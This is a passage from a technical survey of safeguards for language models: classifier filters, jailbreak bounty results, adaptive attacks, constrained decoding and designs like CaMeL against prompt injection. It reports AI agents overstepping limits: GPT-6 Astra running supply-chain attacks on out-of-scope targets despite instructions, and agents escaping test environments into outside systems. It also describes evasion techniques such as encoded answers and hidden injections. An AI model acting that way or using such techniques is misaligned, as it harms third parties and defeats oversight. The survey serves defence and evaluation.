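Here s_t is the score after token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By the end, training uses the classifier's highest score so far, which also determines whether the program stops the answer. Using the maximum from the beginning could make training unstable, because it would correct only the highest-scoring token in each answer.

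### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also causes more false refusals. Because harmful requests are rare, false refusals can outnumber correct ones even when the false refusal rate is low. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the blocked requests are harmful.

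The harmful share of blocked requests would fall to 2.4% if the false refusal rate were 0.38%, and rise to 16% if it were 0.05%. A developer therefore can't treat one blocked request as evidence that a user means harm, even with a filter that most people would call accurate.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that blocked the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. Under one limit, the filters could raise the refusal rate on a public collection of longer conversations by at most half a percentage point.

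### A prototype that refused too much

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the programme, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

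None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. Under this standard, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports.

Simon Willison objected on his weblog that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. How much a partial jailbreak matters depends on the attacker. Sharma and colleagues are mainly concerned with novices who need help at every stage of a long process. In their simple model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. A novice who needs detailed answers at all of ten steps would have a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of success, while an expert stuck on one step would have a 60% chance. The ten-question test is therefore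 better evidence about novices than about experts.

One report at first seemed to answer everything. The output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a software error let up to 128 further tokens through to the user. Tests of the classifier alone would have missed this error because it was unrelated to how well the classifier recognised harm.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a tenth of the programme's prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low probably because participants had changed the questions so much to avoid the safeguards that the answers were no longer very harmful. Even so, the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful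 attacks on these prompts.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. The bounty programme's results apply only to that version.

### The version meant for use

For a more practical version, Sharma and colleagues added many more examples of harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. They had discarded prompts that failed against a model without refusal training, so the 86% is much higher than an ordinary attacker should expect.

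Refusals in 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The increase was larger for harmless chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with rules on all four kinds of weapon, the false refusal rate was about 1.74%. The much lower figure for the practical version may therefore be partly due to its narrower subject.

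Anthropic then opened a filtered Claude model to the public for a week in February 2025. According to its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants had succeeded by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was only borderline universal, because its finder had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method to several questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

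Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a novice with no grader would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal service it could fix weaknesses as soon as it noticed them. But a real attacker might have more than a week, and would have no reason to report a jailbreak that worked.

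### Reading the question and answer together

Further testing revealed two weaknesses, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Some attackers got a request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless material. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt, which the output classifier had not.

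Disguises of this kind can make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to Claude Opus 4 on a hard multiple-choice science test. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The gap between the two attacks suggests that other attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

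Anthropic responded by replacing its output classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in that context as it is generated. The existing input classifier did this job well without special training, but it was larger than the old output classifier and raised the compute needed for filtering by half.

Cunningham and colleagues then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the larger one. It passes anything suspicious on to the larger classifier instead of refusing it. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra computation but doesn't inconvenience the user, so the developer can set a very low threshold. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the smaller one uses about 0.33. If a tenth of exchanges go on to the second stage, the average is 0.33 + 0.1, or 0.43 units. More efficient software and newer models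 reduced the computation further.

### Probes on the model's internal states

The final design replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which scores text by taking a learned weighted sum of the numbers in the main model's internal states. The main model has already computed those states, so the probe adds little computation. In a worked example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

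Training a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges start harmlessly. If the probe had to call every token of a harmful exchange harmful, it would learn to be suspicious of ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues first average the score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't set off an alarm. They then weight the training error at position t by

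w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_t is the averaged score. Suppose a harmful exchange has scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three positions. The last position gets 99.7% of the weight, and training barely penalises the probe for having judged the first two harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the most confident false alarm, which is the error that would cut off a user's answer.

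On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the attack success rate against the probe alone was about 1.4%, close to the rate against a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

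In the production version, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. Anthropic ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of requests, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe sent to it.

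The table compares the four systems. A serious jailbreak here means one that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Cost of filtering, first system = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
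| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first system in the table increased the compute needed to run the model by about 23.7%, the figure reported in 2025, then the last one increases it by less than 1%.

The gain in accuracy is smaller than it appears in Anthropic's summary. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their updated version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

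The evidence on jailbreaks rests on very few cases. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. A real improvement is therefore likely, but its size for any single system is uncertain. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

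Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the questions in a domain. The one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, was universal by that definition. For the system with two classifiers in sequence, no attack in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

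### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most published defences look strong only because their developers tested them with old attacks. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. They succeeded every time against circuit breakers, the training method that had held average attack success to 10% or less in its developers' tests.

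Four of the defences were filters. Attacks got past three of them over 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. In a separate competition with more than 500 participants, people beat every defence they faced. As a group, the participants succeeded on all of a selected set of tasks, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers but that stacking more of them doesn't solve the problem.

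These results don't transfer directly to Anthropic's filters. At least three of the four filters attacked were small classifiers, and the automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a public service would not reveal. The four also mainly screened for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. Such an instruction can look like a routine office message, whereas instructions for making a weapon are harder to disguise because they have to remain usable.

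Nasr and colleagues also tested whether each defence could be broken, and gave their attacks plenty of computing power. They did not measure how much effort a successful attack took, which Anthropic's programmes are meant to estimate.

Their argument does affect how much weight each of Anthropic's figures deserves. The fall from 86% to 4.4% was measured on a fixed set of prompts. Some were designed to get past classifiers, but none could change in response to a failure. The bounty programmes and the public challenge are better tests because participants knew something about the system and could keep adjusting their attacks.

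### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests safeguards with the companies that build them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI testers have found universal jailbreaks for every system they have examined. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The time needed to jailbreak some systems has risen. AISI compared two models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

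This comparison covers only two leading systems, so it doesn't establish a general trend. AISI found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and it attributes the differences between models mostly to how much each company spends on its defences. As in the agent competition, more capable models were not reliably harder to break, and some may be easier to attack if they can decode messages that their filter cannot.

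The time needed for a jailbreak also depends on the subject of the request. In one comparison from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), it took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

Developers have since given cyberattacks more attention, but experts have kept finding ways past the safeguards. In spring 2026, AISI tested those on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the jailbreak also worked in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

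The same thing happened with the next model, GPT-5.6, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards). AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones it learned of, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

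Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one above $14,200, which is what their unsuccessful search would have cost. Their toolkit combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and OpenAI had already blocked the specific attacks that AISI reported. AISI's experts, by contrast, could invent new methods and change course after each failure. A few hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less than $14,200, so the figure is weak evidence of what a specialist would have to spend.

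### Safeguards around the strongest models of 2026

Filters now restrict public access to abilities that earlier models did not have. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. AISI ran the test with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, so the result gives an idea of what someone would gain from a jailbreak that defeated those safeguards completely. It doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do.

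Developers therefore combine filters with limits on who can use a model. Willison (2026) noted in April 2026 that anyone could use GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not made Claude Mythos, a model with comparable hacking ability, generally available. OpenAI used stricter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity tasks for GPT-6.2 Astra and required extra verification for wider access, the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина reported in *GPT-6 Astra прошла самый сложный кибертест британского правительства*.

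Such tiers ease the problem with thresholds. People who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them, so a strict filter would refuse much legitimate work. If verified professionals can use a less restricted service, the developer can set a lower threshold for everyone else and inconvenience fewer people. The protection then also depends on how carefully the developer checks identities and whether verified users keep their accounts secure.

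Monitoring accounts reveals patterns that a single blocked request can't. Anthropic suggests watching for users who trigger the filters repeatedly, investigating them, and updating the filters if those users have found a weakness. False refusals don't occur at random. If they did, a rate of 0.1% would give a harmless user about a 1 in 8 million chance of exactly three blocks in ten requests. But a toxicology student may trigger the same filter every day, so someone still has to look at what the user was asking.

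OpenAI's filters are also supposed to stop harmful actions that the model takes without being asked. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt during a simulated security exercise. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

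AISI did not measure how many of these attacks the classifiers would have stopped, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI says developers may also need close monitoring and sandboxes, which isolate a model from outside systems. Both could become less reliable as models get harder to oversee and better at escaping.

Help Net Security reports that in July 2026 AI agents escaped an internal OpenAI security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its own tests, after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. Both incidents began in the developers' own tests rather than with a customer getting past a filter. A filter on the public service can protect against such incidents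 only if the developer also runs it during internal tests.

### What filters leave uncovered

Even a strong filter covers only the subjects its developer chose. AISI found that extra monitoring often protected against one kind of misuse, usually biological, while it remained much easier to get answers to other malicious requests. Some harmful requests within a protected subject needed no jailbreak. Anthropic can write new rules and generate new examples quickly, but each added subject brings its own false refusals, and many more harmless requests resemble requests for help with fraud or hacking than with nerve agents.

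Filters also depend on the developer running the model, because anyone who has the weights can run it without the filters. Once the weights are public, the developer can't repair a weakness either. According to Davies, breaking a model with public weights takes about 15 times less effort than breaking a closed one. Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few defences that would still apply.

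Most of the favourable figures come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's researchers designed the filters, chose the questions and measured false refusals on private traffic. They also withheld some details for security reasons, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. AISI provides an independent check, but it often doesn't name the company whose model it tested, and it could not confirm that the final repairs for GPT-5.5 worked.

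AISI argues that safeguards can delay misuse, but it doesn't expect them to prevent all of it, because building a model with a given ability becomes cheaper over time and some later models will have weak safeguards or none. Strong filters on the leading models give others time to prepare before such models appear, for example by repairing vulnerable software. AISI calls this period an adaptation buffer.

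A draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, grades jailbreaks on a similar basis. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale gives the most weight to how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores zero for that part of the grade. A jailbreak's score would therefore fall once a comparable model without filters became available, and the filter it defeats would then be preventing less harm.

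## Constrained decoding and limits on what an output can do

In constrained decoding, the operator specifies in advance what form an answer may take, and the program that picks the tokens cannot produce anything else. Unlike a filter, this doesn't depend on detecting harmful answers. It gives a stronger guarantee than training or filters can when a product needs only a few kinds of answer. The guarantee covers very little if the product needs free text, and the operator may then get more protection by limiting what the text can do.

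### How a grammar removes answers

The operator writes the rule as a formal grammar or as a finite automaton, a simpler device that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a text. In the procedure that *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, a parser reads the text so far at each step and lists the tokens that could still lead to a legal text. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, and picks the next token in the usual way. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) notes that this requires no change to the model or the prompt. The program does need access to the model's next-token probabilities, which some commercial services keep private.

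Suppose an operator asks a model whether a customer's message requests a refund. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.08 and everything else 0.90. A grammar that accepts only "yes" and "no" rules out everything else. Dividing the two remaining probabilities by their total, 0.10, gives "yes" 0.2 and "no" 0.8. After either word, the grammar allows only the token that ends the text.

Constrained decoding guarantees that the grammar accepts every completed output. This holds for every prompt, including undiscovered jailbreaks, because a prompt can change only the model's scores, and the program removes illegal tokens regardless of score. Safety fine-tuning can't provide this guarantee because the softmax gives every text a nonzero probability.

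In practice, a length limit can cut off a text before it is complete, and the parser can contain errors. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the simplest version of constrained decoding also assumes there is always a legal next token. When there is none, the program has to go back and try a different path.

The guarantee doesn't determine which of the permitted outputs the model will produce. A prompt can still raise the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.99, and if "yes" triggers a payment, such a prompt is all an attacker needs.

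### Correct form and harmful content

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks that required structured output. Each task had a schema, which specifies the output's fields and the type of value each field may hold. Without constraints, each model followed the schema in 78.6% to 92.9% of its outputs. With constraints, all outputs followed it. The constraints eliminated every type error, but the models still made content errors, such as calling the wrong functions in a multi-step task.

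Harm usually depends on content too. Suppose a model fills in a form by choosing one of eight categories and one of four levels of urgency. There are only 32 possible outputs, and a person can check them all. If the form also has a comment field that accepts any text of up to 200 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^940 possible comments, and the grammar permits instructions for making a weapon as well as a polite note. This field restores most of what the model could express without the grammar. The operator could replace it with a choice of stock phrases, which amounts to the pre-approved list of outputs that Glukhov and colleagues described.

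More advanced constraints can check some of a program's meaning. According to *AGDecode* (2026), existing decoders can guarantee that a program's values have the right types and that it uses variables only where they are defined. These checks prevent many bugs, but a program that erases a disk can still pass them.

A grammar supplied by a user can work against safety training. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that misuse of constrained decoding could produce valid but malicious tool calls. The operator must therefore control the grammar.

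### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking, which removes illegal tokens at each step, can make some legal texts far more common than the model's own probabilities would suggest. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar that accepts only 17 strings of five binary digits, which are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If the model considers all strings equally likely, each legal string should have a probability of 1/17. Masking instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask allows only more zeros.

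Masking gives a different result. Both 0 and 1 are legal first digits, so the program picks each half the time. After a 0, it can only continue to 00000, so that string has a probability of 1/2. The other 16 strings split the remaining half equally, at 1/32 each.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the correct rule for each step. The probability of the next token should be proportional to

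P(token | text so far) × c(text so far + token)

where c is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would finish with a legal text. In the example, c is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1. The two products are 1/32 and 1/2, so the program should choose 0 with a probability of 1/17. Masking in effect treats c as 1 whenever a legal ending exists, however unlikely the model is to reach it.

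This can stop a model from following its instructions. When Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. With masking under the same grammar, it did so only 30% of the time, because the program so often got stuck on 00000.

Calculating c exactly is usually impractical because c depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues therefore estimate it from earlier samples, using a method called ASAp that starts out the same as masking. After each sample, ASAp records how much probability led to illegal texts and lowers its estimates of c along that path. The estimates converge to the true values, but this can take a long time.

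In tests with Mistral-7B that drew 2,000 samples for each problem, 1,588 samples from ASAp correctly solved one programming problem, compared with 12 from masking. On another problem, 69 samples from ASAp were correct, compared with 363 from masking. For some problems, ASAp's distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. A chatbot user who wants one answer gets no benefit, because the first sample from ASAp is no better than one from masking.

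Later researchers have tried other ways to reduce the distortion. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches a target distribution through a long series of random changes. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the grammar during reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to write well within it.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) claims to prove that constraints do no harm if the prompt and the expected output format stay the same. This claim and that of Park and colleagues can both be right. At each step, masking divides the probability of a legal token by a sum that is at most 1, so no legal text becomes less likely than it was without the grammar. The distortion arises because some legal texts gain more probability than others. In the example with 17 strings, 00000 rises from 1/32 to 1/2, while the other legal strings stay at 1/32.

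Masking therefore never makes a harmful text that the constraint allows less likely on a given prompt, and it may make the text much more likely. The operator can rely on masking only to exclude texts that the constraint forbids.

### Steering by a learned safety score

Since a grammar can't detect harm, some researchers use a trained model to score the text as it is written. These methods steer the model towards a different answer, whereas the classifiers described earlier can stop an answer midway. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) trains a scorer to predict from unfinished text how good the complete text will be. The program can use the score to adjust the probability of each token, or generate several short continuations and keep the highest-scoring one.

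*SafeDecoding* (2024) uses a second model, trained as a safety expert, to adjust the original model's token probabilities. This defence cut the success rates of four jailbreaks from 88–100% to 0–4% on Vicuna, and from 2–32% to 0–4% on Llama 2. These results don't show how well the method would withstand adaptive attacks, which broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. Tan, Dong and colleagues write in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* that earlier methods of this kind often reject harmless content.

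*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) addresses needless interventions with a rule similar to masking. For each possible next token, let V be the probability that the complete answer will be safe if the model adds that token and then continues on its own. The program removes every token whose V is below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If V is known exactly, the answers are on average at least as safe as before, and every partial answer has a probability of at least c of ending safely.

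Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the rule would interfere with an answer that would have been safe anyway. If the model answers every prompt safely with the same probability p, the limit is

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

If p is 0.95, a threshold of 0.2 would interfere with at most 1.3% of safe answers, a threshold of 0.5 with at most 5.3%, and a threshold of 0.9 with at most 47%. A low threshold therefore preserves the model's ordinary behaviour but guarantees little safety. At 0.5, the theorem guarantees only an even chance of a safe answer, though the actual chance may be much higher.

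In practice, the program must use a learned estimate of V. Einbinder and colleagues show how to choose the threshold from a sample of safe answers so that the limit on needless interventions still holds. Their method doesn't restore the safety guarantee, and it assumes that future prompts resemble those in the sample, but an attacker looks for unusual prompts on which the estimate is wrong.

### Safety with probability one

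Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a stronger guarantee. "Almost surely" is the mathematical term for "with probability one". They treat writing an answer as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence under a limit. The state is the text so far, and each decision is the choice of the next token. A choice has a task cost, which is low for helpful answers, and a safety cost, which a trained cost model assigns. They want the lowest task cost among answers that satisfy

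Σ γ^t · C_safe(y_t) ≤ d

Here C_safe(y_t) is the safety cost of token t, γ is a discount factor and d is the safety budget, which is 10 in the paper's tests.

Ordinary methods limit only the average safety cost. If the limit is 10, a system meets it even when half its answers score 0 and the other half score 20. Ji and colleagues want every answer the system can produce to stay within the limit.

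They therefore add the remaining budget to the state and impose a penalty n when it runs out. With a finite penalty, the best strategy might still accept a small risk. For example, a one in a billion chance of a penalty of 1,000 adds only a millionth to the expected cost. Ji and colleagues let n grow to infinity, so any positive probability of exceeding the budget makes the expected cost infinite. A strategy with a finite expected cost must then give zero probability to every answer that exceeds the budget.

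The proof is correct, but it covers only an optimal strategy with finite cost and assumes that one exists. Such a strategy exists for a given prompt only if some answer is within the budget, such as a refusal that the cost model scores as safe.

Their program, InferenceGuard, approximates this strategy by search. It generates many continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and extends those, up to 128 tokens. In one version, a small network uses the model's internal states to predict how helpful the answer will be and whether it will stay within the budget. If none of the continuations seems safe, the program tries once more, avoiding the tokens it has already tried. If that fails too, it continues with what it has, so it can return an answer that exceeds the budget, which the optimal strategy in the theorem would never do.

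Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B, which does, on a public set of safety prompts. In the table, beam search is a simpler search that uses the same safety budget.

| Model and method | Answers within safety budget | Helpfulness score | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B alone | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B with beam search | 61.8% | 8.69 | 82 |
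| Alpaca-7B with InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B alone | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B with beam search | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
| Beaver-7B with InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

InferenceGuard was clearly better than beam search on the model without safety training, but 9% of its answers still exceeded the budget. On the safety-trained model, beam search provided most of the improvement. Both methods took more than 30 times as long as the model alone, which would be a serious obstacle for a chatbot.

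The same cost model guided the search and determined whether each answer was within the budget. The 100% therefore means that every answer was within the budget according to the cost model, and a person might have disagreed. A search for low-cost text may even favour answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. The theorem has the same limitation, because it counts an encoded answer as safe if the cost model scores it as harmless.

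A method can also achieve a high safety rate while giving useless answers. One rival method kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within the budget, but its helpfulness score was close to zero, and many of its answers were short fragments.

Ji and colleagues show that search can make a model's answers to ordinary harmful requests score as much safer under a given cost model. They leave jailbreaks to future work, so their results don't establish how well the cost model would withstand an attacker. Despite the theorem, InferenceGuard therefore has much the same weakness as an output filter.

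### Restricting the effects of a text

When a model can act through tools, the operator can restrict its actions without restricting its text. In a typed tool call, each argument must have a specified type, such as an order number or an amount of money. Constrained decoding can guarantee that the call has the right form, and ordinary software can then check its content. For example, a refund tool might accept only orders that belong to the current customer, pay at most $50 per order and refund each order only once. If the customer has three orders, even a completely jailbroken model can't pay out more than $150.

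This follows the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each part of a system should get only the permissions it needs. An assistant that summarises emails needs permission to read them but not to send or delete them. If it can't send email, an attacker can't make it send any, whatever they get it to write.

Such limits are especially useful against prompt injections, which succeeded far more often than direct messages in the agent competition described earlier. A common defence is to train or instruct the model to ignore hidden instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that this gives no formal guarantee and can fail against adaptive attacks.

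CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading untrusted material, such as emails and web pages. A privileged language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. The plan is a Python program (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A second, quarantined model processes the untrusted material and has no access to tools. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the operator's security policies before every tool call.

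Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The privileged model writes a program that finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step that forwards the user's other messages, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the email. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return the wrong account number. But the interpreter records that the number came from the email, and a policy can block payments to accounts the user hasn't approved.

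The developers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while attackers try to mislead them through the data they read. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". The paper suggests that this loss of utility will probably shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

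The design inevitably makes the system somewhat less useful. A task such as "do whatever this email asks" is hard to plan without reading the email. Strict policies also block some legitimate actions or require the user to confirm them, while looser policies let more attacks through.

CaMeL protects users from other people's instructions, but it treats the user's own requests as trusted. If a user asks for something harmful, the privileged model has to refuse or a policy has to block the action. The interpreter also cannot verify that a summary is true, so a malicious web page could still cause the quarantined model to produce a misleading one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines how an injection can spread from one agent to another when several work together.

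### Three products compared

Constrained decoding is ideal for a program that sorts support tickets into 12 categories, because the categories are the only possible outputs. A customer who writes a jailbreak into a ticket can at most send it to the wrong queue, and the operator can limit that damage by making sure no category triggers an irreversible action. With so few outputs, the program can easily avoid the distortion by calculating the model's probability for each complete category name and dividing each by their sum. A category also carries at most 3.6 bits of information, and customers usually don't see it, so the bit-by-bit leak that Glukhov and colleagues describe would be impractical.

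A coding agent has to write long and varied programs. A grammar can keep the code well-formed, but it can't determine what the code will do when it runs, and no algorithm can predict this for every program. Sandboxing is easier, because a sandbox only has to block a forbidden action when the program attempts it. The operator can deny the agent access to the network, to passwords and to systems that customers use. Few coding tasks need permission to publish software packages, and withholding it would hinder supply-chain attacks like those GPT-6 Astra carried out in AISI's simulations.

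These limits depend on the software that enforces them, and OpenAI's agents have escaped from one test environment. The limits also stop applying once someone copies the code out of the sandbox, so people still need to review that code. If the agent reads web pages or bug reports from strangers, a design like CaMeL can prevent that material from changing the agent's plan.

An open chat assistant benefits least from these methods. The operator can restrict its purchases and other tool calls, but it mainly produces free text, and readers decide how to use that text. A grammar that allowed useful answers on most subjects would allow harmful ones too. A safety score can steer decoding, but the form that Ji and colleagues tested is slow, and the method works only as well as the score. For harmful information, the operator still has to rely mainly on trained refusal, filters and the removal of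 dangerous knowledge.
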